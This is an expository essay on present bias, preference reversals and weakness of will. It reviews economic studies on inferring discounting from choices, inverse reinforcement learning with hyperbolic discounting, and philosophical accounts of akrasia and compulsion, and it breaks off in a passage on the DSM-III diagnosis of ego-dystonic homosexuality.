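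A gap between wanting and liking does not by itself refute rational addiction. Clara gets less from smoking once she is hooked, but she wants it more because abstaining has become worse. Becker and Murphy's model can explain any case in which the drug gives relief instead of pleasure. It has more trouble with Robinson and Berridge's proposal that cues can trigger strong wanting long after withdrawal is over, when the drug offers little pleasure or relief. In that case, an observer who inferred Clara's pleasure from what she would pay would overestimate it. Calling her smoking a mistake still requires an assumption about value, because people want many things for reasons other than enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge's theory also does not show that addiction is an irresistible compulsion, because a person may be able to resist a strong urge.

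### A finding that fits every account

Smokers tend to discount the future more heavily than non-smokers. Hofmeyr (2015), in *The Economics of Addiction*, found this in most of the experiments he reviewed and in his own analysis, although he criticised many of the earlier ones for using hypothetical rewards and unsuitable statistics. The result may reflect a bias, but Becker and Murphy also predict it, because in their model impatient people are more likely to become addicted. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need to know whether the extra impatience lies in delta or in beta. As Hofmeyr points out, an experiment can measure beta only if some of its rewards are available immediately, or if the researcher assumes that present bias extends beyond the present. Even then, the experiment would not show whether smokers were impatient before they started or became so by smoking.

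## Procrastination and present bias: what timing reveals

Present bias is hard to detect in smoking because each cigarette changes what the next one is worth to the smoker. People pay a parking fine or file a tax return only once, so an observer doesn't have to allow for habit. But Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that timing alone can't establish present bias, even when someone leaves such a task until the last day. They cite Brown and Previtero, who classed people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline. Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future can misread her values, as a small example about a gym shows.

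### Three agents at a gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits of exercise 30, each one step after the last. She can also go home for a reward of 0, either before or after joining. She discounts hyperbolically, which here means that a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), so it counts in full now, for half at the next step and for a third at the step after that. Unlike beta, this weight keeps falling as the delay grows, but both can make a ranking flip.

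At the front desk, joining and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home. Once she has joined, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so going home is better. Skalse and Abate define three agents who deal with this conflict differently:

- A resolute agent keeps to the ranking it had at the desk. It joins and exercises.
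- A naive agent joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home and has paid 1 for nothing.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without joining.

All three agents have the same reward function and the same discounting. To an observer, the resolute agent looks like a consistent person who values exercise, and the sophisticated agent looks like someone with no interest in it. Only the naive agent behaves oddly, and it might have changed its mind for a good reason, such as finding the gym crowded. If the agents discounted exponentially, with a constant delta and no present bias, all three would behave identically. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to preference reversals.

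### When the observer knows the discounting

Skalse and Abate ask how much of a person's reward function an observer could recover if the observer already knew that she is naive and exactly how she discounts. They assume that she is noisily rational, so the chance of each action depends on how much better or worse it looks to her than the alternatives, and that the observer knows these chances exactly.

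Without present bias, all the reward functions that fitted her behaviour would recommend the same course of action in that environment. With present bias, they can recommend different actions if a helper wants to correct her discounting. In the table, Dora has the rewards from the gym example. Eva likes being a member, but finds exercise a slight nuisance and gets no benefit from it. Both are naive and discount as described above.

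| | Dora | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| How much better joining looks than going home, at the desk | 1 | 1 |
| How much better exercising looks than going home, after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising with no discounting | 14 | −1 |

Dora and Eva behave identically, even in how often each exercises on a whim. But a helper who gives later rewards their full weight should get Dora to exercise and leave Eva alone.

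Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs are very common. Their Theorem 8 shows that if two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to matter, given the number of possible situations, then there is an environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly all environments, provided that the two discount functions weight the next step differently relative to the present one. Ben and his helper meet this condition if the helper gives full weight to the future, because the next step has a weight of 0.7 for Ben and 1 for the helper. Both theorems hold for resolute, naive and sophisticated agents.

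The theorems assume finitely many situations and actions, a fixed limit on the number of steps, and a particular form of noisy choice. Their other assumptions favour the observer, who, unlike any real observer, has unlimited data and knows the discount function. But each theorem concerns behaviour in one environment, and an observer who could change the environment might learn more. For example, if the gym asked new members to decide at the desk whether they would exercise, Dora would say yes, because her total is 1 if she exercises and −1 if she joins and goes home. Eva would say no, because her total is 0.5 if she exercises and 1 if she goes home.

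*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) offers a more hopeful result, giving conditions under which an investor's choices reveal both what she values and how she discounts. The observer needs to know her complete plan for saving and spending. The investor must also give each calendar date a fixed weight, perhaps a high one for the year when a child starts college, and keep the same weights as time passes. She never changes her mind as Dora does, so the result offers little help with present bias.

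### Present bias or a cheaper day

Heidhues and Strack consider an observer who hopes to infer beta from when people complete a task. In their model, the task is more burdensome on some days than on others, and each day's burden comes independently from the same distribution. The person sees today's burden and decides whether to do the task or wait. If she misses the deadline, she incurs a penalty. Even someone with no present bias has a reason to wait, because the task may be less burdensome tomorrow.

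Suppose Ann and Ben each have two days to pay a fine. Each day is equally likely to be easy, ordinary or bad, and missing the deadline brings a penalty of 20 later.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cost of paying on an easy day | 1 | 1 |
| Cost on an ordinary day | 7 | 4 |
| Cost on a bad day | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost tomorrow | 6 | 5 |
| Tomorrow's cost as felt today | 6 | 3.5 |
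| Penalty as felt on the last day | 20 | 14 |

Ann and Ben both pay the fine on the first day if that day is easy, and otherwise on the second day, whatever it is like. An observer therefore sees the same pattern from each of them, with a probability of one third that they pay on the first day. But they have different reasons for waiting when the first day is ordinary. Ann is right to wait, because paying costs her 7 today and an average of 6 tomorrow. Ben waits even though paying costs him 4 today and an average of 5 tomorrow, because tomorrow's 5 feels like 3.5 to him.

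With more days, the person's decision still comes down to a cutoff, and she does the task if today's cost is below it. On the last day, the cutoff is beta times the penalty. For a sophisticated person with a delta of 1, each earlier cutoff follows from the next one:

k_t = beta × E[c × 1(c < k_{t+1})] + P(c ≥ k_{t+1}) × k_{t+1}

Here k_t is today's cutoff, k_{t+1} is tomorrow's cutoff, and c is tomorrow's cost. The first term covers the case where she does the task tomorrow. It is the cost she will then incur, averaged over all possible days and weighted by beta. The second term covers the case where she waits again.

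Heidhues and Strack prove that this cutoff never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's beta. Among people who have not yet done the task, the proportion who do it each day therefore stays the same or rises. The model predicts a rush before the deadline for everyone, so a rush is not evidence of present bias.

Heidhues and Strack also prove the converse for people who are fully sophisticated or fully naive. For any beta, almost any delta and any completion pattern that never falls towards the deadline, some distribution of costs would lead a person with that beta and delta to produce exactly that pattern. For sophisticated people, the proof relies on completion rates showing only how often the cost is below each day's cutoff, not how large the costs are. They put a lump of probability at each cutoff, matching the rise in the completion rate from one day to the next, and then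 solve for cutoffs that make the person's behaviour consistent.

The distribution in this proof includes days on which doing the task is a pleasure, which would be strange for a parking fine. Ruling out such days hardly helps an observer learn beta, as another example from Heidhues and Strack shows. In it, paying a fine is always a cost, people have thirty days to pay, and failing to pay costs them 5. One person has a beta of 1 and a median cost of paying of about 2.7. The other is sophisticated, with a beta of 0.8 and a median cost of about 1.6, and her costs vary proportionally more. On each of the thirty days, their chances of paying, if they have not paid already, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, both chances are about 73 per cent.

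Knowing the average cost and how much it varies would not solve the problem either. If the observer doesn't know the penalty, some cost distribution with that average and variation makes the completion pattern fit a perfectly patient person with no present bias.

Refusing an earlier deadline is no better as evidence, because in this model even a sophisticated person with present bias never wants one. It would leave her fewer chances to do the task on a day when it is easy.

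### Estimates that depend on an assumed distribution

Researchers can still estimate beta by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs. To test how reliable such estimates are, Heidhues and Strack simulated someone with no present bias who had five days to complete a task. The net benefit of doing it on a given day came from a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely. Their imaginary analyst knew the exact completion rates, the mean and spread of the benefits, and that delta was 1, and was wrong only about the distribution's shape. The table gives the best-fitting value of beta under each assumed shape.

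| Shape the analyst assumes | Beta if the person is naive | Beta if the person is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

An analyst who assumes the wrong distribution finds present bias in a person who has none, with estimates of beta ranging from 0.56 to 0.82. Checking how well each model fits may not reveal the mistake. The normal distribution fits the data almost perfectly, so an analyst who chose the best-fitting of the four wrong distributions would confidently report that the person is naive, with a beta of about 0.82. The extreme-value distribution, which gives the worst estimate, is common in applied work because it simplifies the calculations.

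More data may not help. The estimates remained well below 1 when Heidhues and Strack gave the analyst 30 or 60 days of behaviour. In a version where the person really was naive, with a beta of 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days grew. These examples show that a precise estimate of beta from task timing may mostly reflect the assumed distribution, though they do not show that published estimates are wrong.

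### What richer records add

Heidhues and Strack suggest also asking people, at the end of each day, what they would pay to be rid of the task. For example, a tax office might offer to have someone else complete the return immediately, with no hassle. If a person waits because the task may be less of a burden tomorrow, waiting should quickly become less attractive as the deadline approaches, because she has fewer chances left. Present bias makes waiting attractive even when only one chance remains, so the appeal of waiting falls more slowly.

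A single answer can't show whether Ben is present-biased. At the end of the first day, he would pay up to 3.5 to be rid of his fine, but so would a consistent person who expected it to cost 3.5. In Heidhues and Strack's simulation, an observer who had five days of such answers and knew that delta was 1 could say only that beta was between 0.82 and 1.28. With twenty days of answers, the observer could estimate beta closely if delta was known, but if it was unknown, a beta of 0.84 still fitted the answers. These calculations also assume that the person is sophisticated and that her answers are exact.

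Even observing how a person responds to several deadlines may not show whether they are present-biased. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) simulated fines that rose by 20 after each of three deadlines, on days 20, 40 and 60. Completion rates climbed before each deadline and dropped after it. A beta of 0.8 lowered the rates but left the pattern the same. Heffetz and colleagues then adjusted the distribution of costs, mainly by reducing the highest possible cost from about 1,485 to about 1,090, and the rates for a beta of 0.8 almost matched those for a beta of 1. With enough data, an observer who knew the general form of the distribution could in principle tell the two betas apart, but Heffetz and colleagues think the differences are too small for this to work in practice.

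They also consider forgetting, which is neither present bias nor a choice to wait. Someone who has forgotten a fine isn't weighing its cost, so a reminder might help her more than a larger penalty. Forgetting can produce patterns that varying costs cannot, so it may be easier to detect than present bias, but they doubt that real data would usually vary enough to show it.

Another approach is to find a variable that changes what a choice will bring later but not what it brings now. Economists call the assumption that a variable meets this condition an exclusion restriction. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use margarine as an example. Households tend to stay loyal to the brand they last bought. A rival brand's price does not change how much a household enjoys its current brand today, but it helps to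 predict future prices, and so whether loyalty will be expensive. If the rival's price affects how often the household chooses its current brand over a non-margarine spread, the size of the effect shows how much weight the household gives the future.

The observer can infer beta × delta from a restriction of this kind if it applies to the last decision before the end, because the household discounts the next period by both factors. To separate them, the observer needs at least three periods, since only delta affects how the household trades off two future periods. Abbring and colleagues show that two suitable restrictions usually narrow beta and delta to a limited number of possible values. However, they assume that people are sophisticated and that the observer knows the distribution of the random influences on their choices. A wrong assumption about that distribution misled Heidhues and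 Strack's analyst.

Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates can be poor. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of beta and delta varied widely, but their product stayed close to the true value of 0.4. A model without present bias, fitted to the same kind of data, gave a delta of 0.40. The data could therefore be used to estimate how much weight people gave the next period, but it was hard to tell from them whether the reason was impatience or present bias. Abbring and colleagues suggest that researchers should instead look more directly for reversals.

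### Choosing in advance and on the day

The best-known example of a reversal comes from the economist Richard Thaler, who observed in 1981 that many people would prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. They give both answers on the same day, so the answers don't show anyone changing their mind. Testing for a reversal requires asking the same person about the same dates twice, once in advance and once when the earlier date arrives.

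Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, did this with 697 students, aged about 16, at four high schools in the Chinese city of Guiyang. In the first week, the students chose how to divide rewards between the second week and the fifth. Taking more in the fifth week usually increased the total, at interest rates that varied between questions. In the second week, they answered the same questions again, but could now have the earlier reward that day. The students made separate choices about money, healthy food and unhealthy food, and the researchers carried out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random. No students dropped out between the two sets of choices.

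At the median, students took 2 per cent more food and 4 per cent more money on the earlier date when they chose on that day. Cheung and colleagues estimated a beta of 0.69 for healthy food, 0.71 for unhealthy food and 0.65 for money. The estimated bias looks large next to such small changes because beta also depends on how strongly the students preferred to spread rewards evenly, which the researchers had to estimate from the same choices. Some evidence suggests that the measure captures a lasting trait. Students who were more present-biased about one kind of reward tended to be more present-biased about the others. Those who were more present-biased about money and healthy food were more likely to drink alcohol and had lower grades.

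Some experiments find no present bias for money. Cheung and colleagues report that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about when to do unpleasant work, and found present bias for the work but not for the money. One explanation is that people can borrow and save outside the laboratory. If someone can borrow at 5 per cent, she should wait for any later payment that earns more than that, and borrow if she wants to spend the money now. Her choices then reveal the interest rate she faces but not her beta. If this is right, choices about work are a better guide to present bias, because people cannot easily borrow an hour of effort.

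Cheung and colleagues point out that a similar problem may affect effort. Someone who does an extra task for the experimenters today may do less housework or studying, so she may not lose any leisure. They also note that if borrowing and saving hid present bias for money, their students should have shown it only for food, yet they showed it for money too. The students came from poorer families than the university students in most such experiments, and may have had less access to credit. Both findings could then be right, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

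### When new information explains a reversal

A person who changes her mind between an advance choice and a spot choice may have learned something in between. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) ask which reversals new information can't explain. They assume that people have a most preferred option and like other options less the further those options are from it. They show that, under this assumption, the data rule out time consistency only if people always reverse their advance ranking of some pair of options.

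To see why the test is so demanding, suppose someone orders lunch a week ahead and can have salad or pizza. Pizza is better for her by 1, unless she has an upset stomach, which has a one in ten chance of happening and makes pizza worse by 20. In advance, salad is better on average by 1.1 (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1), so she orders it. On the day, she knows how her stomach feels, and if she can change her order, she switches to pizza nine times out of ten. An observer who saw only her choices would probably conclude that she lacked self-control, even though she has no present bias.

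Looking at the average change doesn't remove the difficulty. In an example in the appendix to their article, Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who splits some work between an earlier and a later date. In advance, she expects it to be equally unpleasant on both, so she splits it evenly. When the earlier date arrives, she can revise the split. The average revision, on a suitable scale, is

average of log(L / N) + log(beta)

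N is how unpleasant the work turns out to be now, and L is how unpleasant she now expects it to be later. If the total is negative, she tends to move work to the later date.

Suppose N is always 1, but she is equally likely to learn that the later work will be half or one and a half times as unpleasant as she thought. The average logarithm is then about −0.14, so a consistent person would postpone as much work, on average, as someone with a beta of 0.87 who learned nothing. If the news is about today's work instead, the average is about +0.14, and a person whose beta is 0.87 appears to have no present bias.

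To produce an apparent beta of 0.7, the news would have to raise or lower the unpleasantness of the later work by about 70 per cent. Surprises that large seem unlikely for a routine task over a week. So if people's advance expectations are right on average, the formula is a reason to distrust small measured biases more than large ones.

Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify time inconsistency when people can put a price on the alternatives. In the lunch example, the person would pay up to 1.1 in advance to have salad instead of pizza. On the day, she would pay 1 for pizza nine times out of ten and 20 for salad the other time, which averages 1.1 in favour of salad. The advance price equals the average price on the day, as it should if she is consistent. If she had present bias and pizza tempted her on the day, the two prices would differ.

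Present bias and new information may not account for every reversal. In an experiment that ran over several dates, Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans and tracked whether they followed them. Many people reversed their choices, and many wanted to keep their options open. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain this behaviour. People who expect to learn something have reason to keep their options open, but people who know they have present bias might prefer fewer options.

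### Which ranking to follow

A helper who knew Dora's rewards and discounting exactly would still have to decide which of her rankings to follow, as with Ben. Skalse and Abate observe that when preferences shift as hers do, there is no single clear sense in which one policy is better than another.

With hyperbolic discounting, a helper who wanted to follow Dora's earlier ranking would have to decide how much earlier, because her rankings at different earlier times can differ. Suppose joining had a reward of −2.5 instead of −1. At the desk, joining and exercising would be worth −0.5 (−2.5 − 8 + 10), so she would go home. But on the previous day, with everything one step further away, the same plan would have been worth about 0.9 (−2.5/2 − 16/3 + 30/4), so she would have intended to join.

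This problem does not arise with beta if delta is 1. A person's advance rankings then all agree, and only her ranking at the moment of choice differs, which makes it easier to treat the long-run view as her own. But the advance rankings may agree only because she makes them all while the effort is still some way off. She may give the effort too much weight once she is in the gym, or she may have given it too little at home, and the same beta would describe her choices either way.

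## Acting against one's judgement, and desires accepted later

An observer who can't tell from Dora's choices which of her rankings to follow could ask her what she thinks best. But people often give a clear answer and then act against it. In 1979 the philosopher Michael Bratman described Sam, a depressed man who is well into a bottle of wine although he needs to get up early with a clear head. A friend assumes Sam thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

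Sam may be freely choosing to drink against his own judgement, or he may be unable to stop. He may not really hold the judgement he reports, or he may hold it and be mistaken.

### What might be happening when Sam drinks

The philosopher R. M. Hare would have doubted Sam's word. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he argued that judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it, and that a person who sincerely tells himself to do something does it if he can. So if Sam keeps drinking, either he can't stop or he doesn't really think he ought to. Perhaps he only means that most people would say he ought to. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that traditional economics also rules out weakness of will, because it treats whatever people choose as what they prefer.

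Some cases seem to fit neither of Hare's explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes J. L. Austin's example of a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per person. Austin takes two, perhaps against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or gobble. He remarks that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

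Donald Davidson tried to explain such acts in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). By his definition, Sam shows weakness of will if he drinks intentionally, believes that he could abstain, and judges that abstaining would be better, all things considered. Davidson was certain that people act this way, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that a person who judges one act better than another wants to do it more. The second is that a person who believes he is free to do either of two acts will do the one he wants to do more, if he does either intentionally.

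Davidson's solution depends on treating an "all things considered" judgement as conditional. Sam judges that abstaining looks better in the light of all his reasons, but he has not concluded outright that it is better. A detective can likewise say that the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty. Davidson's two principles apply only to outright judgements, so Sam can drink without violating them. He is still irrational, because a rational person does what he judges best on all the reasons available to him.

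According to Tenenbaum, Davidson also held that the weak-willed person judges outright that the act he performs is better. An observer would then have to choose between Sam's judgement in favour of abstaining and his judgement in favour of drinking. Davidson's account favours the first, since Sam reached it by considering all his reasons. But Bratman's Sam says outright that abstaining would be best, and nothing in the story suggests that he is holding back from that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later philosophers think that Davidson did not show how weakness of will is possible.

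In *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), Richard Holton argued that weakness of will is a failure to keep a resolution, rather than action against one's judgement. A resolution is an intention that a person forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton gives the example of a man who is convinced by all the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is acting against his judgement, but Holton thinks we would not call him weak-willed. Holton counts breaking a resolution as weakness only when it is unreasonable to revise it. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be merely stubborn to continue once the thirst became severe.

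He later withdrew part of this claim. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and May say that acting against one's judgement and revising a resolution too readily usually go together, and that it was rash to claim that only the second matches the ordinary notion of weakness of will. The distinction is still useful to an observer. If Sam resolved on Monday not to drink tonight, he expected to want the wine and decided in advance not to act on that desire, whereas if he merely thinks it best to abstain, he may never have considered how much he would want it.

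Sam might also change his mind. At six o'clock he thinks it best not to drink, at nine he thinks a bottle will do no harm, and the next morning he thinks he was right at six. He never acts against the judgement he holds at the time, so this is not akrasia. According to the 2016 article *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Holton came to think that temptation often shifts people's judgement like this, and that a resolution helps because it includes a further intention that blocks the shift. The article objects that temptation could undermine the further intention just as easily.

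| Reading | What Sam thinks best beforehand | What he thinks best while drinking | Can he abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | Abstaining | Abstaining | Yes |
| A resolution too readily revised | Abstaining, and he resolves to | Either | Yes |
| A shifted judgement | Abstaining | Drinking | Yes |
| Compulsion | Abstaining | Abstaining | No, or only at extreme cost |

Asking Sam while he drinks might reveal that his judgement has shifted, although he might give whichever answer embarrasses him least. We can't use his answers to tell akrasia from compulsion, because he would report the same judgements in both cases.

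### Whether weak people could have resisted

Gary Watson argued in *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977) that the act does not distinguish akrasia from compulsion. Mele sets out the argument in *Weakness of the Will* (2005). Suppose a woman judges it best not to drink, chooses not to, and then drinks. If she was able to resist, something must explain why she didn't.

Watson considers why a drinker who judged it best to abstain might drink anyway. If she chose not to resist, he says, she no longer judged it best to abstain. If she made too little effort because she thought more wasn't worthwhile, she had also changed her judgement, because judging it best to abstain includes judging it worth the effort. If she underestimated the effort she would need, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness. The only explanation Watson has left is that she was unable to resist, in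 which case a weak drinker is no freer than a compulsive one.

Mele replies that people can choose against a judgement while still holding it. In his example, a boy called Alex thinks it best to cut his palm to become blood brothers with a friend. He picks up the knife, intending to do it at once, but stops on purpose when the blade comes close to his skin. He hasn't changed his mind about what is best, and he is upset with himself for backing out. He soon tries again without looking, and succeeds. Mele explains that how near and vivid something is affects how strongly it moves a person, but need not affect how good or bad they think it is.

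The story seems coherent, so Watson needs an argument for his claim that choosing not to resist always involves a change of judgement. But the story does not prove that Alex could have gone ahead on his first attempt. The best evidence that he could is that he succeeded soon afterwards, and the only thing he did differently was look away.

Evidence of that kind is important to what is probably the best reply to Watson, which Smith gives in *Rational Capacities*. Smith distinguishes people who have a capacity but fail to exercise it from people who lack it. A chess player who misses an easy checkmate had the capacity to see it if she sees such moves in most similar positions. Similarly, a weak drinker has the capacity to bring her desires into line with her judgement but doesn't use it, while a compulsive drinker lacks it. Tappolet, in *Self-control and Akrasia*, presents this as one of several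 accounts of free action on which people need not choose what they judge best.

In Watson's view, a weak drinker gives in to a desire that someone with ordinary self-control would have resisted, while a compulsive drinker has a desire that even that person could not have resisted.

On either account, the observer has to look beyond a single evening. It would help to know whether Sam puts the bottle away when his sister visits or when he has to drive. Trials with vouchers similarly showed that many addicted people can abstain when they have an extra reason to. Such evidence doesn't fully answer Watson, because it doesn't explain why someone with the capacity to resist failed to use it tonight. But chess players also miss easy moves for no reason they can name, and we don't usually conclude that they couldn't have seen them.

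In *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, Gorman argues that people act compulsively when they act on a desire only to get rid of it. Gorman doubts that the difference between compulsion and weakness of will lies in whether a person could resist. A student who goes to a party when she thinks she should study is weak-willed, because on reflection she would still give some weight to going. Someone who takes a drug only to silence a craving may see no other reason to take it.

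This distinction would matter to a helper. The student probably values parties to some extent, so a helper who never let her go to one would deprive her of something. The drug user might be just as content if the craving went away by itself, so a helper could try to remove the desire without satisfying it.

Gorman also warns that some apparent compulsions have other explanations. A woman who keeps going back to check the oven may believe that her building will burn down if she doesn't. If so, her problem is a false belief, and her checking makes sense given that belief.

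### Bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains both giving in to temptation and resisting it by the way people discount the future. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), he treats a person as a series of selves who share some goals but not others. Each evening, Sam's current self wants to be sober in general but also wants to make an exception for that night.

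Suppose drinking gives Sam a reward worth 6 the same night, and abstaining gives him one worth 10 the next day. Like Dora, he gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). If he considers only tonight, drinking is worth 6 and abstaining is worth 5, so he drinks. The table shows what happens if he expects to repeat tonight's choice on later nights.

| Nights he considers together | Drinking on all of them | Abstaining on all of them |
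|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

With four nights at stake, Sam prefers to abstain, though his tastes and discounting have not changed. Hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's value steeply over the first few days but more slowly after that, so the later mornings still somewhat affect his choice.

Ainslie argues that present bias (beta) explains this less well than hyperbolic discounting does. In his example, four widely spaced rewards are together worth 2.15 times as much as the nearest one alone to someone who discounts hyperbolically, but only 1.11 times as much to someone who discounts exponentially at a steep rate. The objection depends on that steep rate. If Sam had a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1, he would drink when considering one night (6 against 5) but abstain when considering two (9 against 10).

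Sam can't make four nights' choices at once, because tomorrow he will be free to choose again. On Ainslie's account, Sam treats tonight as a test case. If he drinks tonight, he will expect to drink on later nights too, and will have less reason to hold out on any of them. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating once but everyone loses if cheating becomes normal. Sam's later selves can't punish tonight's Sam for drinking, but they may lose confidence in the rule and drink as well.

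People usually get around a personal rule by finding an exception. A drinker may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then perhaps that birthdays and Saturdays don't either. Ainslie thinks that a rule against drinking at all is easier to keep than a limit, because it leaves less to argue about. He points out that most smokers and about half of alcoholics quit, whereas only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. Dieting differs from quitting in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, cites better evidence that firm rules matter. Observant Orthodox Jews who smoke, but never on the Sabbath, reportedly do not crave cigarettes that day.

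Experiments support the idea that people become more patient when they combine choices. Kirby and Guastello offered students smaller sums of money soon or larger sums later. Many more students took the larger sums when they made five choices at once than when they expected to choose each time. The researchers found the same pattern with slices of pizza. Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats, too, were more willing to wait for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice settled the next three trials. In these comparisons, though, the experimenters tied the choices together, whereas Sam has to do it himself by treating tonight as a precedent.

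Holton doubts that people can usually do this by belief alone. A smoker would have to believe both that resisting the next cigarette will lead her to quit for good and that smoking it means she never will. Many smokers quit only after several attempts, so she has little reason to believe that one more cigarette would be decisive. Holton also notes that keeping a resolution usually takes effort and doesn't feel like one desire outweighing another.

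If Ainslie is right, values are even harder to infer from choices. He accepts that an observer cannot use his account to predict a unique choice from a person's incentives. Two people with the same rewards and the same discounting may behave differently because one sees tonight's choice as a precedent and the other as an exception. Keeping a rule doesn't prove that it serves the person's values either. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie warned that personal rules can become compulsive, as they might for a dieter who can no longer enjoy a meal with friends.

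### How often people give in

Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave smartphones to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, to find out how common such conflicts are. The phones signalled seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported whether they had a desire or had just had one, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

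Participants reported 7,827 desires, nearly half of which conflicted at least somewhat with another goal. They tried to resist about 42 per cent of their desires and acted on about 17 per cent of those, compared with about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist. These figures imply that people tried to resist but still acted on about 7 per cent of all the desires reported.

Those cases are the closest the study comes to measuring akrasia, but they may include compulsion and reasonable changes of mind. Someone who wants a nap and has a deadline has conflicting goals, but she may not judge it best to stay awake. People may also be more likely to remember trying to resist when they succeeded. The results suggest that people can resist most everyday desires, even when those desires conflict with something else they want. They provide little evidence about whether an addicted person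 can resist a craving.

### When the judgement is the mistake

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett discussed a case in which it would be disastrous to assume, as is natural with Sam's drinking, that a person's judgement reflects his values and that acting against it is the error. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery when he comes to believe that he ought to turn him in, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When Huck gets the chance, he can't bring himself to do it, and he despises himself for his weakness. A helper who took Huck's stated judgement as his values would help him hand Jim over.

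Nomy Arpaly, in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), argues that a person's best judgement is just another belief, and can be wrong. Her example is Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless, sad and unmotivated, but she dismisses these feelings whenever she reconsiders. Her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and she has little in common with the people who are thriving in the programme. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement, but quitting fits many more of her other beliefs and desires than staying does. Arpaly concludes that Emily would be acting rationally without knowing it.

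Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily would still be reasoning badly, since she would be ignoring her own conclusion. They may be right, but that does not mean quitting is bad for her. A helper who wanted to serve Emily's values would need to know whether her feelings responded to something real about her life in chemistry or only to a difficult month.

Tappolet argues that Huck's act even shows self-control. His sympathy for Jim makes him respond to reasons that he leaves out of his judgement, such as their friendship and Jim's desire for freedom. If self-control is the capacity to govern oneself according to one's reasons, Huck shows more of it by protecting Jim than he would by obeying his conscience.

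Huck is a poor test of a method for finding out what people value, because slavery is evil and so it is easy to side with his sympathy. Another boy might be convinced by abolitionists that slavery is wrong, but hand Jim over out of affection for Miss Watson. Most of us would say that he betrayed his values, even though he acts from affection and against his principles, as Huck does. An observer who treats the two boys differently may just be inferring their values from the observer's own morality.

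One way to avoid this, following Arpaly, is to ask how much of the rest of a person's mind supports the act. Huck likes Jim, trusts him and has shared a raft with him, while his belief that he should turn Jim in rests mostly on what adults have taught him. An observer could ask the same about the other boy, and might find that he really cares more about Miss Watson than about Jim's freedom, in which case his values are worse than Huck's.

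### A diagnosis based on rejecting a desire

American psychiatrists faced a similar question about which of a person's conflicting desires to trust. The American Psychiatric Association decided in 1973 that homosexuality was not in itself a mental disorder, but the third edition of its diagnostic manual, published in 1980, included a diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality. A desire is ego-dystonic if it conflicts with how a person sees themselves or wants to be. The diagnosis was for people who wanted heterosexual relationships but felt little or no heterosexual arousal, and said their homosexual arousal was unwanted and a persistent source of distress.

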